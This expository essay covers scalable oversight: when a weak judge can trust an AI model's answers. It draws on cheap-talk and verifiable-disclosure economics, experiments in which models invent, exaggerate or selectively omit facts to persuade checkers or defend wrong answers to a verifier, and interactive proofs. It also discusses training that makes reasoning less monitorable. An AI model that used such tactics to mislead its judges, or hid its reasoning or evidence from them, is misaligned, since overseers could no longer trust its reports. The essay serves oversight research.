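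On GSM8K, seeing the reasoning seemed to help the weak judges. Qwen3-8B's accuracy in judging its own answers rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94.0% of those answers were right, and Qwen3-8B accepted 99.0% of them after seeing the reasoning, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done about as well. Tu and colleagues also made a set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On that set, accuracy fell when the judges saw the reasoning, from 67.9% to 57.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 95.7% to 90.0% for GPT-4o.

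This is disappointing because a judge can check the steps of a mathematical argument. But the judges had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, so they had little chance to check anything. They also had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, so a judge who thought an answer was probably right but wasn't sure would count as rejecting it.

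Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one stating that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, and left the answers unchanged. When these sentences came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24.4% to 1.0%. The effect on most judges was smaller when the sentences came at the end. Making some of the sentences false usually lowered acceptance further, though adding more false sentences did not do so consistently. The judges reacted strongly to how well the text flowed, which a model can improve without improving its answers.

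Tu and colleagues suggest that a judge who can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to be able to assess the reasoning behind it, since that involves checking many steps. This is persuasive for factual recall. If a judge doesn't know when Toyota first came to the United States, reading several paragraphs of text another model generated from memory won't help much. The argument is less persuasive when each step is easier to check than the whole problem, as in the factoring example.

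### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

The reasoning can still contain useful clues if nobody has trained it to look good. In an example from Tu and colleagues, a model answers that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but notes in its reasoning that some sources date the first import to 1957, the reference answer. A careful judge would treat that remark as a reason to look the date up.

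Training could remove such clues. If a developer rewards reasoning that a grader finds convincing, the model will learn to leave out its doubts, and the reasoning will become cheap talk as well. This is a reason to hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward, so that the model gains nothing by polishing it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning that an overseer could learn less from the reasoning about what a model was doing. It also discussed hiding reasoning from automated graders. Hiding it removes one source of pressure, but the reasoning may still become less informative, for example if the model no longer needs to write it down to solve the task.

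### What if the model is honest?

Developers also try to train models to be honest, rather than rewarding only acceptance. If the training works, the model will give weaker arguments for answers it doubts. The judge can't be sure of this, but sometimes she doesn't need to be. Suppose the model is honest with probability q. If it is honest, 30% of its wrong answers look convincing, and if it isn't, 80% do. Accepting only the convincing answers then earns 0.08 + 0.30q, which beats the 0.10 from accepting everything if q is above about 7%. But when the model is right only half the time, the judge earns −0.40 + 0.50q, which beats rejecting everything only if q is above 80%.

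A weak preference for honesty may not keep a model from arguing for false answers. Suppose the model gains 1 when its answer is accepted and loses 0.3 when it argues for something it believes is false. It will still argue for the false answer whenever a good argument would turn rejection into acceptance. Barton studies senders who care mainly about the outcome but also slightly about the receiver or about telling the truth. These concerns help communication when there are only two possible facts, but not always when there are more. In one of his examples, a salesperson who cares about the customer communicates less than one who doesn't, because persuading customers would require letting some of them make a costly mistake.

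Honesty can be measured to some extent. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for language models whose interests differ from those of the people they advise, compares the models against the limit on N. With a bias of 0.05, a purely strategic adviser can distinguish at most three levels in equilibrium. Reliably distinguishing ten would be a sign of honesty, because the model would be revealing more than any such equilibrium allows. Using fewer than three would prove little, because a strategic adviser may also be in a less informative equilibrium.

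Honest models also make mistakes, and a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer will give its best arguments for it. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning could have misled judges even if nobody trained it to deceive them. An honest model's explanations are useful only to the extent that its mistakes show in them, for example as hesitation or a step that doesn't follow.

### Shared interests and further conversation

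Most users and developers want right answers, so the interests of judge and model may be closer than in the worst case. In the insurance example, even a modest overlap of interests makes the customer much better off than she would be without advice, and other kinds of conversation can help her more. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, show that for almost every level of bias, both sides can gain if some messages get lost or garbled. They credit the idea to Roger Myerson, who imagined a sender with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation she is in. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether the sender released it, so the sender is willing to send news that it would otherwise withhold. Blume and colleagues also describe work by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, who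 found that exchanging messages before the main report can nearly always improve on a single message.

Noise of this kind does not help when the model gains equally from every acceptance. In Blume and colleagues' equations, every message is equally likely to get lost, so the chance of loss drops out of the sender's decision. The model still picks the explanation most likely to be accepted.

The judge can bring the model's interests closer to her own by penalising mistakes. Suppose the model gains 1 when she accepts an answer, and she later audits a share d of accepted answers and imposes a penalty k for each wrong one she finds. A model that knows its answer is wrong expects 1 − dk from acceptance, so it gains by admitting the error only if k is greater than 1/d. If she audits 5% of answers, the penalty must be more than 20 times the reward. The penalty doesn't deter mistakes in answers the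 audit can't check, such as a forecast for 20 years ahead.

### Reputation

People often trust advisers they can't check because the advisers want to protect their reputations. Blume and colleagues summarise a model of this by the economist Wojciech Olszewski. In the model, some senders always tell the truth, the others want the receiver to think they do, and the receiver has some private information. If the other senders care enough about seeming honest, they reveal everything in the only equilibrium. The receiver's private information matters because it gives her a chance of noticing a lie.

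For an AI system, reputation has to work through training or through the developer. A developer that sells a model to millions of people has a strong incentive to protect its reputation, but the model may have no such incentive if its training rewards each answer separately and later events don't change the reward. The developer can give the model this incentive only by rewarding honest answers. To do that, it has to find out which answers were honest, which is the judge's original problem. A good record on questions with known answers gives limited reassurance about other questions, especially if the model can tell the two kinds apart.

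Explanations usually contain some claims that the judge can check and others that she can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this mixture with a game in which one language model describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and another has a limited budget for checking the facts. The describing model is penalized if a reliable check contradicts it. In tournaments among five models, the describing models switched between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out, depending on what the other model could check. Models that were good at describing often did poorly as checkers.

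## Verifiable disclosure: evidence that can be withheld but not faked

A used-car dealer can call any car reliable, but can show an official inspection certificate only for a car that passed. Calling the car reliable is cheap talk, while showing the certificate is what economists call verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker may stay silent or be vague but cannot produce evidence for something false. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes the two by the messages available to the speaker. In cheap talk these are the same whatever the facts, but in verifiable disclosure they depend on the facts, because each message must be true, though it need not be the whole truth. In an example from *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), a seller whose diamond weighs one ounce may say that it weighs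 at least half an ounce, or say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two.

### How silence becomes bad news

Grossman asked whether a seller could conceal a product's poor quality by staying silent. He assumed a single seller who would never deal with the buyer again, since that seller has the strongest reason to mislead. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller labels it "at least six". Buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more.

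The same reasoning works when the speaker can only show the evidence or withhold it. Suppose AI coding firms sell programs that pass 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of a client's acceptance tests, with each result equally likely. A firm knows its program's result and can attach a test log that it cannot forge. The client pays £100 for each test she expects the program to pass.

| Passes the client expects from a silent firm | She pays for silence | Firms that gain by showing the log |
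|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | £200 | Those with 3 or 4 passes |
| 0 to 2 | £100 | Those with 2 passes |
| 0 or 1 | £50 | Those with 1 pass |
| 0 | £0 | None |

Each time the better firms show their logs, the average quality of the firms still withholding theirs falls, so the best of those gains by showing its log too. Economists call this process unravelling. In the end, the client treats silence as bad news, and every firm with at least one pass shows its log, although no law requires it. The firms still receive an average of £200 per program, as they would without the logs, but the client learns which programs to use.

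*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal any piece of data about his product but may not misreport it. The buyer's best policy is to assume that the salesman is hiding something very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls extreme scepticism. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Grossman also considered qualities that are impractical to describe or check, such as how well a factory built a car. A seller can offer a warranty against something the buyer will notice, such as a breakdown, and buyers will suspect low quality if the warranty offers less than full cover. An AI developer could likewise promise to pay if a program crashes. The result assumes the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, so it applies better to a program that runs on the developer's own servers than to one the client keeps modifying.

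### Conditions for unravelling

Unravelling needs evidence that exists, and a judge who knows that it does. Showing the evidence has to be cheap, and the judge has to be able to read it and has to assume the worst when it is missing. The evidence must also be hard to fake, which is a problem with language models, because they can make up a quotation or a test log. Most of what a model attaches to an answer is therefore cheap talk until the judge does something with it:

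| What the model supplies | Cheap talk until the judge | What the model can still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation from a document | Finds it in the document | The surrounding text |
| Citations of studies | Opens the studies | Studies that found the opposite |
| Test results | Reruns the tests, or gets the log from a system the model cannot alter | Tests that failed or that it never ran |
| Formal proof | Runs the checker and reads the statement | Nothing that affects whether the statement is true |

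Cost can stop the process early. If preparing a log costs £60, a firm with one pass would clear £40 by showing it, which is less than the £50 it would earn by staying silent at that stage, so firms with 0 and 1 passes both stay silent. Quoting a document takes a model almost no computing, while a formal proof can take many hours of it, so a missing quotation should worry a judge more than a missing formal proof.

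The judge's scepticism matters just as much. A client who always assumes a silent firm's program is average pays £200 for it, so no firm with two passes or fewer gains by showing its log. The silent firms' programs are worth only £100 on average, yet the firms have not told her anything false.

### When the model may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast. When a manager stays silent, investors can't tell whether the forecast is bad or doesn't exist, so managers with bad news can withhold it.

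In the coding example, suppose some firms have no log, their programs are as good as anyone's, and they can't prove that the log doesn't exist:

| Firms with no log | Client pays for silence | Firms that hide a log |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £71 | Those with 0 passes |
| 20% | £108 | Those with 0 or 1 |
| 50% | £157 | Those with 0 or 1 |

The client prices silence correctly in every row, so greater scepticism would only make her underpay the firms that really have no log.

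An AI system that reports finding no studies on a question is in a similar position, because the user can't tell whether it found nothing or withheld unwelcome results. A missing proof is even less informative when the problem is hard, since many true statements have no known proof.

A model can also show part of its evidence and hide the rest. Suppose 70% of programs are right, and each test passes 95% of the time for a right program (some tests are faulty) and 70% of the time for a wrong one. If the client picks five tests and the program passes all five, the chance that it is right rises to 91%. If instead the model runs 20 tests and shows her only five real passes that it chose, the chance stays at about 70%, because almost any program, right or wrong, passes at least five of 20 tests.

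Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding. A developer can bring an AI system closer to that condition by having the surrounding software record every search, document and test run in a log that the model cannot edit. The client in this example then needs only the number of tests run and the number passed.

### When the judge can only accept or reject

Titova and Zhang point out that unravelling depends on stronger evidence always getting the speaker a better outcome. A judge who can only accept or reject rewards a strong case no more than an adequate one, so models with strong cases may not disclose the evidence that distinguishes their cases from adequate ones.

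Suppose the payoffs are as in the earlier examples, so the judge accepts an answer if its chance of being right is above two thirds. The model has a record that determines this chance for each answer, and every chance from 0 to 100% is equally common. Whenever the chance is at least one third, the model discloses only that fact. Those answers are right two thirds of the time, which is just enough to persuade the judge, so she accepts two thirds of the model's answers. She earns 0 on average, the same as if she rejected everything.

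If the judge saw the exact probability that each answer is right, she would accept only the top third of answers and earn 0.17 per answer. But the model has no reason to show more than "at least one third" for an answer with a 95% chance of being right, because she already accepts it on that evidence. Titova and Zhang prove that when the judge has two actions and the facts vary finely enough, there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker does as well as if he could commit to a disclosure policy before learning the facts. The judge can avoid this equilibrium by refusing any answer that comes without an exact probability. The model's best reply is then to give the probability whenever it is above two thirds.

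How the judge treats missing evidence matters even when the evidence would be a complete proof. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and can prove every right answer. If the judge accepts answers without proofs, the model gains nothing by supplying them, and she earns 0.10 per answer. If she rejects unproven answers, the model proves everything it can, and she earns 0.70. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the model's payoff is higher in the one without proofs.

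Being able to prove things can therefore help or hurt the speaker. Titova and Zhang note that in some games every equilibrium with verifiable messages is better for the speaker than every equilibrium with cheap talk, while in other games the reverse holds. For example, if a model is right only half the time, the judge accepts none of its answers under cheap talk, but accepts the correct half if the model can prove them.

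The reverse can happen when the judge has a middle option. Suppose a customer can buy nothing, a trial or a full contract, which earn the developer 0, 2 and 3 respectively. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the product works, so she buys the trial. Under cheap talk the developer always earns 2. If the developer can prove that a working product works, it will, because a full contract pays more. The customer then takes silence to mean that the product doesn't work and buys nothing, so the developer earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.5.

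### Evidence that proves only part of the claim

Sometimes speakers can prove only part of the truth, which Lipman and Seppi (1995) called partial provability. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) summarises later research on games in which evidence is coarse or certifies only some facts. Speakers in these games often reveal part of what they know, and many equilibria are possible, depending on how the receiver would interpret messages that nobody sends in equilibrium.

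Gieczewski and Titova's own example shows that scepticism also depends on knowing which conclusion silence supports. A centrist incumbent knows whether the left-wing or the right-wing challenger would be better for a voter, and he can either prove it or say nothing. The voter gains 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent. If he says nothing and she still thinks the two challengers equally likely to be the better one, she re-elects him. She could force him to reveal what he knows only by treating silence as a sign that one particular challenger is better. They find that reading implausible, because he has the same reason to stay silent whichever challenger is better. A judge can treat silence about whether an answer is correct as a sign that it is wrong, but a model's silence about which of two treatments is better may not favour either one.

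Citations are the most familiar case of partial proof. Suppose a woman asks an AI system whether a supplement lowers blood pressure. It answers yes, cites a trial, and quotes a sentence from the paper reporting that pressure fell by 6 points in patients who took the supplement. The quotation is accurate, but the next sentence in the paper reports the same fall in patients who took a placebo. The quotation proves that pressure fell in the treated group, but it doesn't support the claim that the supplement lowered it.

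Suppose the system gives 100 answers with citations like this, and 70 are right. Of the 30 wrong ones, 6 cite a paper that doesn't exist, 6 cite a real paper but invent the quotation, 10 use a real quotation that the rest of the paper undercuts, and 8 fairly quote a trial that larger trials contradict. With the same payoffs as before:

| What she checks, cumulatively | Wrong answers she still accepts | Average score |
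|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 0.10 |
| The paper exists | 24 | 0.22 |
| The quotation is in it | 18 | 0.34 |
| The rest of the paper agrees | 8 | 0.54 |
| Other trials agree | 0 | 0.70 |

Once she has found the quotation, she knows the evidence is genuine, but 18 of the 30 wrong answers pass this check, and the remaining checks take longer. A developer who penalised only invented sources would remove the errors that are easiest to catch and might encourage the model to quote out of context instead.

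A reader who knows how drug trials work expects a comparison with a placebo. When the quotation doesn't mention one, she can reason, without opening the paper, that the system would have quoted a favourable comparison if it had found one. A reader who has never heard of control groups wouldn't notice the omission.

### The same derivation can be disclosure or cheap talk

Whether a message counts as evidence depends on who receives it. Suppose a model attaches a derivation to every answer. An expert can check each line, so the model cannot give her a convincing derivation of a wrong answer, and for her the derivation is verifiable disclosure. A novice cannot tell a valid derivation from one with a subtle error. The model can give him a convincing derivation whether or not the answer is right, so for him the same derivation is cheap talk.

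There are degrees between the two. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and a judge catches a share c of the flawed derivations without rejecting any valid ones. If she accepts the rest, she earns 0.10 + 0.60c per answer. An expert who catches 95% earns 0.67, a student who catches 40% earns 0.34, and a novice who catches none earns 0.10, the same as with no derivation.

Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to research on ulcers. A patient choosing between two doctors would value this information highly, but she might need four years of medical school to understand it. The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which she can understand but not check. Similarly, if an explanation simplified for a weaker judge leaves out the steps where an error would show, the judge can follow it more easily but can no longer use it to check the answer.

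A novice can use evidence she can't read if someone or something else can check it for her. Grossman's diamond buyer doesn't need scales, because the warranty lets her return the stone if an objective party finds it weighs too little. Similarly, a novice with a proof checker or an expert on call can treat a derivation as disclosure if the checker or expert is independent of the model and checks the claim she cares about.

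### An experiment with three levels of checking

Mahmud and colleagues tested how language models behave as checking becomes easier or harder, using their game about job applicants, insurance claims and used cars. One model, the sender, knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4. Another, the receiver, has to estimate all the scores. Tools can check half of the facts, but the receiver can make only 2 to 4 checks in the smaller games and 3 to 8 in the larger ones, and it loses points for each check. The sender loses points for each claim it makes. For some facts the sender gains when the receiver's estimate is accurate, and for others when it is high. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion. Every pairing of five models played 90 games of each size.

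They then replayed the game under two other sets of rules, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. In the cheap-talk version, claims were free and the receiver had no tools. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true value of every fact the sender mentioned. Under cheap talk, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. Under disclosure, it largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under disclosure, less accurate in the original game and least accurate under cheap talk.

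The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from one pair of models. The cheap-talk version also changed two things at once, so some of the extra exaggeration may come from claims being free. Under disclosure, the sender still withheld facts, so unravelling was incomplete.

The main tournament also scored how far below average receivers estimated the facts that the sender had omitted. In the games with 24 facts, this score was between −0.02 and 0 for Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, so these models hardly treated silence as bad news. They may have been right, because senders lost points for making claims and so had an innocent reason to leave facts out. Grok omitted facts carrying 8% of the total weight in the smaller games but 50% in the larger ones.

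Receivers differed much more in what they spent on checks than in accuracy. In the games with 12 facts, the score is the accuracy minus the cost of checks, apart from rounding:

| Receiver | Accuracy of estimates | Cost of checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
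| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

GPT-4.1 mini, the only non-reasoning model of the five, matched the others' accuracy but spent two to four times as much on checks. This is fairly encouraging for weak judges, since indiscriminate checking can make up for poor judgment when checks are cheap.

Judges can also learn to check more selectively. Mahmud and colleagues told Grok, which was playing the receiver, how often the best receivers in the tournament had checked each kind of claim, and capped its spending on checks slightly above theirs. In the larger games, its checking costs fell by 19% with no loss of accuracy, and its average score rose by 6.5%. In the smaller games, its score rose by less than 1%.

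## Interactive proofs: what a bounded judge can certify by asking questions

A judge who can make only a few checks needs to know how much confidence they justify. Theoretical computer scientists have worked on this problem since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks questions, usually chosen partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie in any way. In scalable oversight, the model is the prover and the judge is the verifier.

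An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that the verifier will very probably accept a true claim if the prover is honest. Soundness means that she will very probably reject a false claim whatever the prover does. "Very probably" conventionally means at least two times in three, because she can reduce the chance of error by repeating the questioning. If true claims always pass and false ones pass a third of the time, accepting only claims that pass ten independent repetitions cuts the chance of accepting a false claim to (1/3)¹⁰, about 1 in 59,000.

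In the running example, further training could raise the share of wrong answers that convince the judge from 30% to 80%. Soundness caps that share for every possible model, however its developer trained it, so the judge doesn't need to know the model's interests, its track record or how it reached its answer.

### What questioning adds to a written proof

In the simplest kind of proof, the verifier reads a written argument without asking questions. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short written proofs that a computer can check quickly. One example is satisfiability, which asks whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. If such values exist, they serve as the proof. No known kind of short written proof works for every formula that has no such values.

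Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that a fast verifier who can ask questions can check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. Such claims include that no values satisfy a given formula, or that the first player can force a win in a game of limited length.

A main ingredient of the proof is the sum-check protocol, which replaces a claim about every case with a claim about one random case. Take the formula "(x or y) and (z or not y)". With 1 for true and 0 for false, it becomes

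(x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz)

This expression equals 1 when the values satisfy the formula and 0 when they don't, so summing it over all eight combinations counts the combinations that work. The true count is 4. Suppose a prover claims it is 5.

1. The verifier asks for the total with x left as an unknown. The true reply is 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4 over x = 0 and x = 1. The prover needs 5, so it has to send something else, such as 3x + 1.
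2. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 10, and does all arithmetic on remainders after division by 101. The prover now has to defend a total of 31, when the true total for x = 10 is 21. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 choices would have rescued the lie.
3. The verifier does the same with y and then z. Once all three are numbers, she works out the expression herself and compares.

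In the second round the reply is a quadratic, and two different quadratics can agree at up to two points. The lie therefore goes undetected with probability at most 4/101, or about 4%, and she can make this as small as she likes by using a larger prime than 101. She could have tried all eight combinations of three variables, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, and the protocol takes only 100 rounds.

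A proof can convince the verifier that a claim is true without showing her why it is true. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her, and a man claims that their colours differ. She hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the colours differ, he can always answer correctly, but if they are the same he can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, she is almost certain that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called such proofs zero-knowledge. Formally, the verifier must be able to produce a transcript just like the real one by herself, as this woman could by making up coin tosses and filling in the right answers. The transcript therefore wouldn't convince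 anyone else. She is convinced because she knows she chose the swaps at random and kept them secret. Zhang and colleagues set out conditions under which a person's review of a language model's claim would also be zero-knowledge, but they don't construct such a review.

### When a few random checks are enough

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the standard way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds found a much faster way to check a claimed product. Suppose a model gives C as the product of A and B. The judge picks a random list t of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by t. If C is right, the two answers agree. The check takes three million multiplications.

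For a small example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model gives 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists:

| t | A times (B times t) | C times t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
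| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

For matrices of any size, at least half the lists expose a wrong product. To see why, take a column of C that contains an error and pair up the lists that differ only in the entry for that column. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 adds the error to one side of the comparison, so at most one list in each pair can pass. Five independent tests therefore miss an error with probability at most (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. For the large matrices, they take 15 million multiplications instead of a billion. The judge needs only C from the model, but the model has to hand it over before seeing the lists, since otherwise it could design a wrong C that passes.

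Random checks do much worse on a schedule. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a language model that draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser can list the requirements, such as that Lee's keynote must not overlap with Lee's panel, and check some of them at random. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, a single random check misses the conflict 95% of the time. To cut the chance of missing it to 5%, she needs 59 random checks, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That is almost three times the work of checking all 20. Even if she never checks the same requirement twice, she needs 19 checks.

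| Requirements broken, out of 20 | Random draws needed to miss with at most 5% probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 29 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 5 |

Local checks save effort only when a randomly chosen check is likely to catch an error. If even one of the million numbers in C is wrong, at least half of all Freivalds tests detect it, because each test combines many entries. Similarly, a prover that lies about the total in the sum-check protocol has to send a reply that is wrong for almost every x. But Lee's double booking violates only one requirement, so checking any of the others would miss it.

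### A person as the verifier

The verifier in a classical interactive proof is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues put a fallible person in its place. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she does correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does it correctly. If botched checks always let false claims through, a false claim passes with a probability of at most

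q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Her evidence value starts at 1, and she divides it by q̄ each time a check passes. She accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the rate of false acceptances she will tolerate. She rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of time first.

Suppose the judge uses Freivalds' test, so q is one half, and she does each test correctly 98% of the time. Then q̄ is 0.51, and each pass multiplies the evidence by 1.96. If she tolerates 5% false acceptances, the threshold is 20. Four passes bring the evidence to 14.8 and five bring it to 29, so she accepts after five.

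The soundness theorem states that the probability that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts each answer to everything she has asked. The proof treats the evidence value as the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes it all on every check. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the gambler's money by 1.96 with a probability of at most 0.51 and otherwise leaves nothing, so the gambler never gains on average. A gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20.

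The chance that a claim is true depends on how common true claims are as well as on the evidence value. If only 100 of 1,000 claims are true, the judge accepts about 90 of those and up to 31 of the 900 false ones, so about a quarter of the claims she accepts may be false.

According to the completeness theorem, a true claim from an honest model passes with a probability of at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. Suppose the model always answers adequately. With each check done correctly 98% of the time, a true claim survives 5 checks with a probability of 0.98⁵ = 0.90, and 59 checks with a probability of only 0.98⁵⁹ = 0.30. (Her mistakes also weaken each pass slightly, so the schedule now needs 60 passes.)

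With the payoffs from earlier examples and a model that is right 70% of the time, the matrix review earns at least 0.61 per answer, close to the maximum of 0.70. The schedule review guarantees only 0.18. The judge would do better in every way by checking all 20 requirements once, because she would miss a conflict at most 2% of the time and accept 67% of good schedules.

Soundness therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and completeness sets a maximum. If the judge in the matrix example also wants to reject no more than 10% of true claims, only five checks will work, since four passes don't reach the threshold and six checks would wrongly reject 11%. For some tasks no number works. Zhang and colleagues consider a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time. She would need 332 passes, far more than their limit of 20 rounds. She may prefer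 to follow up whatever looks suspicious, but only random draws count under the rule. If she draws at random only a fifth of the time, she needs 1,663 passes.

Splitting a review into small checks can still help a person who makes mistakes on big ones. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a person who multiplies two 20 × 20 matrices directly gets the product right 94% of the time, so they could accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time. Five Freivalds tests, each easier to do, cut this to 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of correct products. However, these figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it accepts correct products more often than the five tests do and rejects wrong ones about as often.

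### Simulations with a model as the verifier

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, with no human participants, in which one language model (the prover) answers a question and splits its argument into checkable claims. A second model (the verifier) challenges the weakest part, then accepts or rejects the answer. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions written by experts, and the tests on it used 513 multiple-choice items.

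| Questions | Prover and verifier | First answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 54% | 4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 96% | 57% | 38% (3 of 8) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 25% | 32% |
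| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 73% | 37% |

With the payoffs from earlier examples, a judge who accepted only the GPQA answers that Haiku accepted would earn 0.44 per answer, against 0.29 for accepting everything. With the Gemini pair, she should ignore the verifier. Following it earns 0.52, against 0.88 for accepting everything, because Flash-Lite failed to accept 81 of the 190 right answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

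In two further tests on GPQA, Sonnet received the right answer and instructions to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences in one test and 9% in the other, where Sonnet also knew that its opponent was a smaller model. That difference could easily be chance. Haiku had accepted more of Sonnet's sincere mistakes (15%), perhaps because those came on the harder questions. None of this tests the theorems, since the verifier chose its own challenges, followed no threshold rule and could accept without asking anything.

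### When each check costs a human judgment

The person in Zhang and colleagues' model checks facts that don't depend on her opinion. In many tasks, though, her judgment partly defines the right answer. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a legal contract, where each passage is right if a competent person would judge it so. They treat these judgments as calls to an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected, and look for protocols that make few calls.

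Shamir's theorem doesn't carry over to this setting. At the end of the sum-check protocol, the verifier evaluates the expression at values such as x = 10, which she can do because she has the formula. A person can say whether a clause is acceptable, but not what her judgment would be if a true-or-false value in the question were 10. Chen and colleagues also recount a proof that no protocol can work efficiently for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

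Suppose the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small share ε of the oracle's answers change. A dishonest model trying to produce a false output then has to falsify more than that share of the answers, so the verifier can probably catch it by judging a few of them at random. The number of judgments needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

Suppose a model claims that most of a million customer complaints concern billing, when the true share is 40%. To support its claim, it has to mislabel at least 10% of the complaints. If it hands over all its labels and the judge then checks a random sample herself, 29 judgments give her a 95% chance of finding a mislabeled one. Without the labels, she would need a sample of about 270 to tell 40% from 50% reliably. If the true share is 49%, she needs 299 judgments with the labels and about 27,000 without them.

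Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study this kind of saving for auditors who test a developer's claims about its own system. They prove that to detect a gap g between the claim and the truth, the auditor must make a number of judgments that grows at least in proportion to 1/g, and either the auditor or the developer must make a number proportional to 1/g². Their protocol allows for honest disagreement, such as two people labeling an ambiguous complaint differently, but it works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement. With a gap of 10% and disagreement of 4%, the auditor needs about 25 times as many judgments as she would with no disagreement.

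A prover can also reduce the amount of data the judge needs. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) considers a verifier who wants the best prediction rule that uses only k of many yes-or-no inputs. If every combination of inputs is equally common, the number of labelled examples she needs with the prover's help grows like 2ᵏ and doesn't depend on the total number of inputs.

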